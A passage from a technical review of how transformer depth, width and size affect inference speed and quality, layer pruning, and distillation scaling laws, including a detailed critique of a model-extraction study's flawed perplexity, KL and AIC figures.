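where W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of the stored keys and values, and B is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second. Two models with equal W and K have the same minimum, whatever their depth. For Qwen2.5-7B, W is 15.2 gigabytes. On an L4, a cheaper GPU that reads 300 gigabytes per second, the minimum is about 51 milliseconds per token, and the L4 reached 81% of the speed this allows. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but reached only 27% of its limit.

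Part of that shortfall comes from the time the CPU takes to launch the many small operations in each layer. When Chen recorded the launches once and replayed them, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. Cutting layers without changing the total size should therefore help more on a fast GPU than on a slow one.

Looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token, are an extreme case because they add depth without adding parameters. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, makes 192 layer passes per token. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reports tests in which the GPU was idle for 65% of the time per token, mainly because of kernel launch overhead. Replaying recorded launches reduced that overhead substantially.

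Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a language model runs on a phone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a maximum of about 19 tokens per second for a model with eight billion parameters, stored at half a byte each and read at 77 gigabytes per second. A copier can speed up a student meant for phones by removing layers or narrowing them, since both make the student smaller.

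When a GPU serves many users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for the whole batch, so arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck for most of the model. For OPT-30B on an A100 GPU, *PAPI* (2025) finds that this shift happens above about 32 users per batch when the GPU processes eight draft tokens per user together. Memory still limits attention, because each user has separate keys and values. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives about 2N operations per token, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text. The time needed to serve a large batch therefore depends mostly on the number of parameters.

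Depth can still affect speed in very large models. For its 285-billion-parameter Xing 4 model, China Telecom compared a 60-layer version with a 45-layer version that had wider layers and a similar total size. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the shallower version had a quarter fewer layers but took only 10% less time per output token and generated 11% more tokens per second. These figures come from a mix of simulation and measurement on Huawei chips.

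### Deep and narrow or shallow and wide

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a model's shape has little effect on its quality. A model with six layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. But they held constant only the number of parameters inside the layers. When they also counted the vocabulary matrices, shallow models looked much worse for their size.

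*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reports enough small models to show how much this choice of count matters. The models have separate input and output matrices.

| Layers | Width | Total parameters | Parameters in the layers | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | 102 million | 50.3 million | 3.435 |
| 16 | 256 | 38.5 million | 12.6 million | 3.929 |
| 2 | 512 | 58 million | 6.3 million | 3.945 |

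The two smaller models are almost equally good. The shallow, two-layer model has half as many parameters in its layers, but nearly 90% of its parameters are for vocabulary, so the deep, narrow model has a third fewer in total. The deep model therefore better suits a copier with limited memory, but the shallow one would probably run faster.

Fahim and Karim argue against depth. In their largest comparison, a model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 had a loss of 2.417, while one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a loss of 2.298. They attribute the difference to training signals that fade before reaching the earliest layers. The paper gives conflicting parameter counts for these two models. The formula with 2Vd gives 6.4 billion for the deeper one and 6.9 billion for the shallower one. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that difference in size would explain only about 0.01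 of the 0.12-nat difference in loss. A bigger weakness is that Fahim and Karim trained each model only once. At a width of 512, their losses rose from 16 layers to 24 and then fell at 32, so some of the variation may be noise.

Other evidence favours more depth, at least from a low starting point. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), on a model developed for the video platform Bilibili, reports that 36 layers worked better than nine at 1.01 billion parameters outside the vocabulary matrices. Fu and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from MobileLLM, a 2024 project on models small enough for phones. These results are consistent with the warning about 64 layers, because depth could help up to a few dozen layers and then stop helping. The students that Gharami and colleagues tested had four to eight layers, far below that range.

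If a copier cares about speed, it is fairer to compare models that take the same time to answer. Fu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 layers on 100 billion tokens, varying the width at each depth. They measured accuracy on eight commonsense tests and the time to generate 1,000 tokens for one user on an A100. For a given number of parameters, deeper models were generally more accurate, though the benefit levelled off. Among models that generated the tokens within three seconds, the most accurate had 12 layers. With a longer time limit, the most accurate models were generally deeper relative to their width.

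Fu and colleagues then fitted a formula in which depth and width each lower the loss with diminishing returns. It predicted the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of larger models to within 5.3%. A designer can time many candidate shapes and, of those that meet the time limit, train only the one with the lowest predicted loss. All these models learned from ordinary text, so the best depth could differ for a student that learns from a teacher's answers.

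### Why some problems need several layers

Average loss can hide what a shallow model cannot do. For example, a prompt might say "Dee reports to Eve. Cal reports to Dee. Bea reports to Cal. Ann reports to Bea." and ask who sits four levels above Ann. In an idealised transformer, the first layer stores each person's manager with that person's name. The second layer follows Ann's entry to Bea's, which gives Cal, and Cal's entry to Dee's, which gives Eve. The third layer follows Ann's updated entry to Cal's, which gives Eve.

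The model couldn't have made the last lookup earlier, because it needed the result of an earlier lookup to identify Cal as the entry to consult. A wider layer can do more lookups at once, but it can't use the result of one that hasn't finished. The distance covered doubles with each layer after the first, so eight levels need four layers and 16 need five. Attention can in principle do better, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes a scheme in which the distance triples with every layer.

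*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) formalizes this idea and proves it in theorems. One of the problems it covers is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path links two points in a network. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for inputs of every size. A depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is enough. If depth stays fixed, the width has to grow faster than any power of the input length.

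The construction handles graphs of up to 128 points with 32 layers and up to 2.1 billion with 80. These figures imply a fixed 18 layers plus two for each doubling in the number of points. Suitable weights could achieve this, but training may not find them. A six-layer student might still handle small graphs, since a different construction might need fewer layers.

A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes "Ann reports to Bea, who reports to Cal", the intermediate result becomes part of the text, and the model can use it from the first layer when computing the next token. A six-layer student that writes 13 tokens runs 78 layers in sequence, about as many as an 80-layer model runs for one token. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Li and colleagues that T written steps are enough to reproduce any logic circuit with T gates.

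Written steps only partly replace extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, on the problems they study, the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length, so adding layers is more efficient. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) also proves limits for one-layer transformers that write out their steps. A student must be able to carry out each step correctly and must learn which steps to write, usually without seeing the teacher's reasoning.

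### Starting from the teacher's layers

Owners rarely train a shallow student from scratch, because they can build it from the teacher's trained layers. In *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Zaki and colleagues (2026) made a 16-layer student from the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They copied the vocabulary matrices and the first 14 layers, froze them, and trained only the last two layers. Halving the depth cut the model's size by 44%, from 8.0 billion parameters to 4.5 billion, and the time to run the MMLU test from 45 minutes to 23.

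With ordinary distillation, the student scored 77.9% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with the teacher's 81.5%. On MMLU, it scored 61.3% compared with the teacher's 67.2%. Wang and colleagues raised the student's scores to 79.7% and 64.4% by adding a loss term based on word meanings and synonyms. When they varied the number of layers, accuracy dropped slightly at 16 layers and sharply below that. Students with fewer than five layers scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

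That collapse may not extend to other five-layer models. A five-layer student in this design would presumably have had three frozen layers that had been trained, as part of the teacher, to pass their output to 29 more. The 16-layer student's scores may overstate its ability, because it trained on a quarter of the benchmarks' own training questions. It beat its teacher on one test of physical common sense.

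Multiple-choice tests can also understate the harm from removing layers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned the shortened models on the original models' answers. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required a written solution.

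They then made recovery easier by training all the weights on school mathematics problems of the same kind as the test, GSM8K.

| Model | Before removal | After removal | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

The composition argument predicts trouble with long solutions, but removing layers also impaired single steps. Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama on 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of each answer. Removing one layer near the middle of the model substantially lowered its accuracy. Writing out more steps would not fully compensate for a student that gets individual steps wrong.

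More training helps, but it has not closed the gap. NVIDIA's Minitron project, described in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), removed a continuous block of half the layers from a Llama model, choosing the block whose removal lowered the score on a commonsense test least. It then distilled the teacher into the remaining layers on 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the resulting model, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score they used as its baseline.

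Owners can also narrow the teacher's layers, and most of the evidence favours that for demanding tasks. Minitron's first paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends cutting width before depth in models of up to 15 billion parameters. *UniComp* (2026) notes that Minitron's narrowed Llama student had a lower loss than the shallow one after the same amount of training. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), narrowing layers worked better than removing them for generation and reasoning, but worse for classification. Ghita and colleagues found that relying heavily on layer removal hurt accuracy but narrowing alone made training unstable, so they combined the two.

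An outsider can't remove layers from a hosted model, because that requires the weights. For large cuts in depth, Minitron recommends matching the teacher's intermediate vectors as well as its logits, but an API doesn't provide those vectors either. The closest substitute is to remove layers from an open model and train the result on the hosted model's answers. This student inherits the open model's knowledge and habits, so the outsider has to use queries both to repair the damage from the missing layers and to teach the student to behave like the hosted model.

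## An experiment with students of four to eight layers

In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami and colleagues trained new layers to replace a teacher's hidden ones, testing five depths with the same teacher and training method. They report that a four-layer student comes within about 10% of a six-layer teacher's perplexity and runs 17% faster. These perplexities are hard to trust because the teacher's is about 50 times what other researchers have measured for the same model.

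### Recovering one layer and training the rest

The teacher was distilGPT-2, a small open model from the company Hugging Face with six layers and a width of 768. According to the model's documentation page, *DistilGPT2*, it has 82 million parameters and is itself a student, trained for a week on eight GPUs to imitate the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million. Because anyone can download distilGPT-2, Gharami and colleagues could restrict the attack to the model's outputs and still look inside it to check their copies.

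The first stage estimates the output projection from the teacher's logits on more than 768 random prompts. The second stage freezes the estimated projection and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, in the student and trains only the transformer layers in between.

The prompts for the second stage come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 2.1 million tokens of training text. The cross-entropy on the real next token has a weight of 0.1 in the distillation loss. The temperature changes with each pass over the prompts. The paper does not give the temperatures or the number of passes, or explain how the students' layers were initialized.

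Gharami and colleagues report that the full attack takes fewer than 10,000 queries and under 24 GPU-hours. They tested the students on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, a larger collection of the same kind.

### The reported trade-off

These are the results on WikiText-2. The gap is the percentage by which a student's perplexity exceeds the teacher's. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two models' hidden vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. A negative speed-up means the student is slower than the teacher.

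| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Gap | KL | Cosine similarity | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 million | 2,013 | 10.27% | 19.26 | 0.9730 | 17.1% |
| 5 | 74.1 million | 1,982 | 8.57% | 17.32 | 0.9741 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 81.2 million | 1,959 | 7.31% | 15.66 | 0.9765 | −3.5% |
| 7 | 88.3 million | 1,922 | 5.30% | 14.37 | 0.9750 | −13.7% |
| 8 | 95.4 million | 1,940 | 6.25% | 13.92 | 0.9760 | −20.4% |
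| Teacher (6) | 81.0 million | 1,826 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Gharami and colleagues recommend six layers as the best balance and four layers where speed and size matter most.

The four-layer student has 17.3% fewer parameters than the teacher. If running time were proportional to the number of parameters, it would also fall by 17.3%, and the student would process 20.9% more text per second. The paper reports a speed-up of 17.1% but does not define it. This figure nearly matches the prediction if it is a cut in running time, but is 3.8 percentage points too low if it is a gain in text per second.

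The close match is partly luck. The six-layer student has the teacher's shape and should run at the same speed, but it was measured as 3.5% slower, so the timings are probably off by a few percentage points. The trend across all five students is more reliable. Each layer holds about 9% of the teacher's parameters and, if the figures are changes in running time, takes about 9.5% of the teacher's time.

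Other measurements of the same family of models suggest a bigger benefit from removing layers. An older version of Hugging Face's documentation describes distilGPT-2 as twice as fast, on average, as GPT-2, which has twice the layers but only about 50% more parameters. If running time is proportional to the number of layers, as it was there, cutting six layers to four would save up to a third of the time. The actual saving depends on the hardware and the batch size. Gharami and colleagues give neither for their timings, so their 17.1% figure may not hold in another setting.

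### A teacher with a perplexity of 1,826

A perplexity of 1,826 corresponds to a loss of 7.51 nats per token. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the teacher is better than that but far worse than distilGPT-2 should be.

Ben Ayad, Mitrović and Granitzer (2024) measured distilGPT-2's perplexity as 36.48 on WikiText-2 and 44.53 on WikiText-103 in *Krony-PT*, a study of another way to compress GPT-2. In *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021) obtained 45.26 on WikiText-103, and 21.13 after further training on that dataset. Hugging Face reports 21.1 after such training. The WikiText-103 results agree closely both with and without further training, but Gharami and colleagues report 1,837 on that dataset.

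Shorter prompts would raise the perplexity, but not nearly enough. *Language acquisition* (2023), a comparison of how children and language models learn, trained models with GPT-2's 12-layer design on WikiText-103 and reached a perplexity of 28 with only 128 tokens of context.

Much weaker models also achieve a perplexity below 1,826. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), which introduced both datasets, reports a perplexity of 96.3 on WikiText-2 for a 20-million-parameter LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. In *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025), a small transformer trained from scratch on WikiText-2, with no teacher and only 64 words of context, had a loss of 6.89 nats, or a perplexity of about 982.

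A model that ignores the prompt and gives each token a fixed probability equal to its overall frequency might have a lower loss than the one reported for the teacher. Its loss follows from figures in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025). With a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens, a code based only on token frequencies needs 10.43 billion bytes to encode 46 billion bytes of web text. That text contains roughly 8.6 billion tokens, so the loss is about 9.7 bits, or 6.7 nats, per token.

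| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.82 | 50,257 |
| distilGPT-2, measured by Gharami and colleagues | 7.51 | 1,826 |
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 6.89 | 982 |
| Token frequencies only, on web text | about 6.7 | about 800 |
| LSTM from 2016 | 4.57 | 96.3 |
| distilGPT-2, measured by Ben Ayad and colleagues | 3.60 | 36.5 |

The comparison is rough, because the small transformer and the LSTM predict whole words, and web text differs from Wikipedia. But these differences could not plausibly explain the 3.9-nat gap between the two measurements of distilGPT-2. The model works, so the researchers probably made a mistake in running or scoring it. Comparing each prediction with the wrong token would produce this kind of gap, for example, but the paper does not contain enough detail to identify the cause.

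The 7.31% gap between the teacher and the six-layer student is a difference of 0.07 nats between two models that both predict text very badly. A student that had learned only token frequencies could have had a lower perplexity than this teacher, and so would have shown no gap. If the teacher had a perplexity of 36.48, a 7.31% gap would put the student at about 39, an excellent result for a model trained on two million tokens. The experiment gives no reason to expect that result, and such a student could easily end up nearer to the LSTM's 96 than to 39.

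The test on WikiText-103 does not make the result more convincing. Gharami and colleagues call it unseen data and conclude from gaps of 5.6% to 10.5% that the students learned the teacher's reasoning instead of memorising prompts. But according to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same validation and test articles, and these sets differ only in vocabulary. If the researchers used the standard test sets, they tested the students twice on the same 60 articles. That would explain why the teacher's loss was almost the same on both, at 7.510 and 7.516.

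### How close the copies are

The KL divergences have no stated unit, and neither nats nor bits gives plausible values if they are averages per token. A student that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits, from any teacher with this vocabulary. All five students are above 10.8, and those with four, five and six layers are also above 15.6. The six-layer student, at 15.66, would therefore be a worse copy than uniform guessing in either unit.

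The KL values are more likely to be on a different scale. Gharami and colleagues may have summed the divergence over several tokens, or kept the factor τ² from the training loss. When they plotted the students' token probabilities against the teacher's, the points had a spread of only 0.048 to 0.056, which does not look like uniform guessing. The KL column can be used to rank the students, but not to judge how close any of them is to the teacher.

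The high cosine similarity is probably weak evidence of a good copy, although the abstract presents it as recreating 97.6% of the teacher's "hidden-state geometry". Hidden vectors in small GPT-2 models all point in nearly the same direction. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in GPT-2's last layer, the vectors of any two words have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) found similarities above 0.90 between the tokens of a single sentence in the small GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 learned from that model and probably has the same property. If so, a score of 0.97 is only slightly higher than two unrelated words would get. The five students' scores also differ by only 0.0035.

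The high similarity is also odd because the first stage recovers the output projection only up to an unknown transformation G. A student trained with the recovered matrix should therefore produce hidden vectors in different coordinates from the teacher's, and the two models' vectors would normally point in different directions even if the student's logits matched the teacher's exactly. The researchers could have undone G before comparing the vectors, or given the students the teacher's real matrix, but they describe neither step. They also don't report how accurately they recovered the matrix, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well the first stage worked.

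### Whether 10,000 queries cover both stages

Gharami and colleagues give 10,000 in one place as the number of queries needed to recover the output projection, and in another as the number needed for the full attack. The first claim is easy to believe, since recovering the output projection of a teacher of width 768 requires only slightly more than 768 complete logit vectors.

The second stage is harder to fit into the budget. In the published pseudocode, the student's training loop calls the teacher on every prompt in every pass. The researchers sampled their prompts from WikiText-2's training set but don't say how many they used. The documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lists 36,718 lines in that set. Sending each line once could take more than three times the stated budget, though the researchers may have used far fewer.

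The count also depends on what one query returns. If the API gives scores only for the token after the prompt, learning from every position in WikiText-2 takes about two million calls. If it gives scores for every position in the prompt, as a model on the researchers' own machine can, about 2,040 prompts of 1,024 tokens cover the text. Four passes would then take about 8,200 calls, and a copier who saved the scores would need only one pass of calls for all five students. A total below 10,000 is therefore possible, but few commercial APIs would return scores for every position. The claim that the attack avoids rate limits is untested, because the experiment involved no provider's rate limiter.

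The method also assumes that the API returns logits for at least 769 tokens, compared with the usual limit of 20, and doesn't round them or add noise. The pseudocode for the first stage collects all 50,257 logits. Gharami and colleagues defend these access assumptions by citing the 2024 attacks on commercial APIs, but those APIs have since changed. The researchers leave APIs that return only top-k probabilities or rounded outputs to future work.

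### Which parts of the depth trade-off survive

The seven-layer student has a lower perplexity than the eight-layer one, but the difference in loss is only 0.009 nats, and Gharami and colleagues report one run per depth. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss of a 300-million-parameter model varies when only the random starting weights and the order of the data change. The standard deviation was about 0.008 nats, which makes it about 0.012 for the difference between two runs. If these students vary as much, chance could explain the 0.009-nat difference, so seven layers may not be the best depth. Each added layer from four to seven lowers the loss by 0.012 to 0.018 nats, which is also too little to rely on individually. The difference between four and seven layers is 0.046 nats, about four standard deviations, and is unlikely to be chance.

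Arithmetic errors undermine two further arguments for particular depths. To show how efficiently each student uses its parameters, the researchers divide its increase in perplexity over the teacher by the difference in their sizes. The six-layer student's perplexity is 133.5 higher than the teacher's, but they report a ratio of −667 per million parameters and interpret it as a sharp drop in perplexity. The ratio is so large because the two models differ by only about 0.2 million parameters, and it should be positive because the student is both larger and worse. The signs for seven and eight layers are wrong for the same reason. No student has a lower perplexity than the teacher on either dataset, although the paper states that some outperform it.

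The other argument uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for its size:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the probability that the model assigns to the data, and a lower AIC is better. Gharami and colleagues report that the seven-layer student has the lowest AIC. It has 21.3 million more parameters than the four-layer student, which adds 42.6 million to its AIC. Its lower loss would subtract only 0.2 million over the training text of WikiText-2, or 9.5 million over all 103 million tokens of WikiText-103. The four-layer student should therefore have a much lower AIC than the seven-layer one on either dataset.

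The experiment also lacks students trained without the teacher's answers. Every student had the recovered matrix and learned partly from the real next tokens in WikiText-2, so some of its ability would have been there without distillation. In their 2021 study, Li and colleagues built a six-layer model from half of GPT-2's layers and trained it on ordinary web text, with no teacher. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 45.19, almost the same as distilGPT-2's 45.26, although distilGPT-2 did better once both had trained on that dataset.

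No replication appears to have been published. Hasan and Vassilev cite the paper as background for their work on feed-forward networks but don't repeat the experiment.

The saving in size still holds, because it follows from the design of the model. A modest saving in time is also credible, though the amount depends on the hardware and batch size. The KL figures support the idea that deeper students copy better, with diminishing returns. KL falls by 1.94 from four layers to five, then by 1.66, 1.29 and 0.45 with each further layer. The students rank in the same order on WikiText-103, but that adds little evidence because the students are the same and the test articles may be too. All this assumes that whatever distorted the teacher's score did not also distort the ranking of the students.

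The estimate of how much removing layers raises the loss is not reliable. Even on the reported figures, depth explains only a small part of the four-layer student's gap. The six-layer student has the same shape as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly, yet its loss is 0.070 nats higher than the teacher's. Going down to four layers adds another 0.028. If those losses are meaningful, training limited the students more than depth did.

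## How large the student should be

A student can fall short of its teacher because it has too few parameters or has seen too little of the teacher's output. The copier needs only more computation to add parameters, but needs more queries to get more output. The right size therefore depends on which shortage limits the student more.

### Parameters and tokens

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. For models that learn from the text itself, with no teacher, they fitted the formula

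L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.220, A = 3,355, B = 18,186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks as the model grows, and the data term, B/D^β, shrinks as the training data grows.

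A copier who collects 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each has five million tokens. The table shows the formula's results for that amount and for 100 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 million | 5 million | 1.58 | 23.6 | 5.52 |
| 1.43 billion | 5 million | 0.62 | 23.6 | 5.44 |
| 143 million | 100 billion | 1.58 | 0.33 | 2.56 |
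| 1.43 billion | 100 billion | 0.62 | 0.33 | 2.20 |

Making the model ten times larger lowers its loss by 0.36 nats with 100 billion tokens, but by only 0.08 nats with five million. The gain is smaller with five million tokens because the data term is 15 times the size term, and extra parameters don't reduce the data term. Ten times as much text would lower the small model's loss by 1.42 nats.

The smallest amounts in the study were a few billion tokens, hundreds of times more than five million, so the predicted losses are rough. They may be too pessimistic, since the LSTM from 2016 did better with only about two million tokens. The comparison between parameters and data is more dependable than the predicted losses.

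### The distillation scaling law

For students that learn from a teacher's probabilities, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a second formula to 697 training runs:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher on real text. N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss that the same student would reach on D_S tokens of ordinary text without a teacher, which the earlier formula gives. The fitted values are:

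| c₀ | c₁ | d₁ | f₁ | A′ | B′ | α′ | β′ | γ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.549 | 522.6 | 1.315 | 0.090 | 2,243 | 24,181 | 0.321 | 0.637 | 0.764 |

The student's loss is the teacher's loss, L_T, plus a penalty. The last bracket makes the penalty smaller for a student that has more parameters or trains on more tokens. The two factors before it depend on how good the teacher is, both in absolute terms and relative to the student. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through L_T. Within the range of the experiments, the formula's predictions were off by about 1% or less.

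For a student with 200 million parameters and a teacher with a loss of 2.0, the formula gives a student loss of 2.54 after four billion tokens, compared with 2.79 for the same model trained on ordinary text. After 128 billion tokens, the losses are 2.47 and 2.48. A teacher's probabilities are therefore most useful when training text is limited, and with enough text a student does as well or better without them.

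The formula breaks down at the few tokens a copier would have. For a student with 143 million parameters, five million tokens and a teacher with a loss of 2.3, it predicts a loss of 2.81. A model of that size would need about five billion tokens of ordinary text to do as well, so each token from the teacher would have to be worth a thousand ordinary ones. The formula also puts the size term at 5.4 and the data term at 1.3, which would make parameters the main limit even with so little data. At four billion tokens the data term is 0.02, so the experiments provide little evidence about how it behaves when data is scarce.

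A tight query budget is thus far outside the range used to fit the law. The students in the study also started from random weights and were trained on the teacher's full output distribution at every position, whereas a copier usually has only the teacher's text and starts with a pretrained student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the law as a result about pretraining.

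### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In the distillation law, a better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the penalty, and beyond some point the penalty grows faster than L_T falls. For the student with 200 million parameters and 128 billion tokens, a teacher with a loss of 2.5 gives a student loss of 2.53, a teacher at 2.2 gives 2.45, and a teacher at 2.0 gives 2.47. This effect is called the capacity gap, and in this example it raises the student's loss by only 0.02 nats.

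Busbridge and colleagues found that the KL divergence between student and teacher always grew as the teacher improved. Small students had the most trouble matching their teachers where the teachers were most confident. They conclude that the gap between student and teacher is in their ability to learn, which depends only partly on size.

A teacher can become less useful with more training, even if its size stays the same. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained one student of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. A teacher with eight billion parameters raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3% when it had been trained on 30 billion tokens, but by 2.8% when it had been trained on 300 billion. A teacher of the student's own size, also trained on 300 billion tokens, raised it by 4.3%. These are relative gains on accuracies of about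 40%, so the difference between 4.3% and 2.8% is roughly 0.6 percentage points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, propose that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. By that rule, an eight-billion-parameter student should learn from a 20-billion-parameter teacher, which is likely far smaller than the leading hosted models. They derived the rule from students that they pruned from the teachers and trained on the teachers' full probability distributions. They also suggest that the gap may matter less when the student learns only from the teacher's text, since it no longer has to match all the teacher's probabilities.

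The best-known evidence from text comes from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025). They trained students on worked solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 and averaged the students' scores on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared teachers of 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and separately compared two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that wrote short solutions and one that wrote long, reflective ones.

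| Student | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Long reasoning hurt all three students with up to three billion parameters and helped the larger ones. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, because only the smallest Qwen student was clearly worse off with the large teacher. The AIME benchmark has just 30 questions, so a single answer moves the average across benchmarks by 0.7 points, which is nearly as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter student lost with the large teacher.

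In a reply, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the training with the same data and also tested the students before training. Distillation had made the student worse in most cases, so the original comparison had mostly compared how much distillation harmed the students.

It had also kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison solved, which removes one benefit of a strong teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues let each teacher contribute all its correct solutions and switched to 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students. When they compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, signs of a capacity gap appeared in eight of the 11 tasks where distillation worked. When they compared short and long reasoning, such signs appeared in two of ten. Most results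 come from single runs on about 100 test questions per task, and no capacity gap held up when the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds.

In two tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's at every student size. The better teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of its advantage disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number. A strong teacher therefore gives a copier who can check answers more usable training data per query.

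The capacity gap does appear in some pretrained students. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 students write their own solutions to mathematics problems while a teacher scored every token. The student with 0.5 billion parameters reached 40.8% with a teacher of 3 billion parameters, 39.0% with 7 billion and 37.7% with 14 billion. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved with every increase in teacher size. The capacity gap is a reason to avoid very small students, or to give them short solutions, but it is not a strong reason to choose a weak teacher.

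### How narrow a student can be

The distillation law treats all parameters alike. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that width sets a separate limit. Their theory starts from superposition, the finding that a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the vector space that stands for some property of the text. Features can share dimensions because few of them are active at once. If each feature is inactive a fraction α of the time, the theory says that one dimension can hold

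g(α) = 1/((1 − α) · ln(1/(1 − α)))

features. A student of width d_S then keeps the d_S · g(α) most important features of its teacher and loses the rest, and no amount of training can bring them back.

Their teacher was Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They counted about 28,700 features, each inactive 99.2% of the time, using a separate network that splits the teacher's vectors into features. That gives room for about 27 features per dimension, so a student needs a width of at least 1,065 to keep them all. A student of width 128 has room for 3,446.

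They then trained five students, all with 24 layers, to match the teacher's distribution at a temperature of 2. Each trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 texts of 512 tokens, or about 0.49 billion tokens in total. The KL floor is the average KL over the last tenth of training, when the curves had flattened.

| Width | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | KL floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
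| 128 | 18 million | 27 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 11 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 3.9 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 2.0 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1.2 | 0.586 |

Wider students came closer to the teacher, as the theory predicts. But the widest student has the same shape as the teacher, so its floor could in principle be zero rather than 0.586 nats. Sarkar and Deka note that its width of 1,024 is still below their minimum of 1,065. That can't explain the gap, because the teacher fits its own features into 1,024 dimensions. By their formula, lost features account for only 0.001 nats of it. They call the rest an architectural baseline, although the two architectures are the same.

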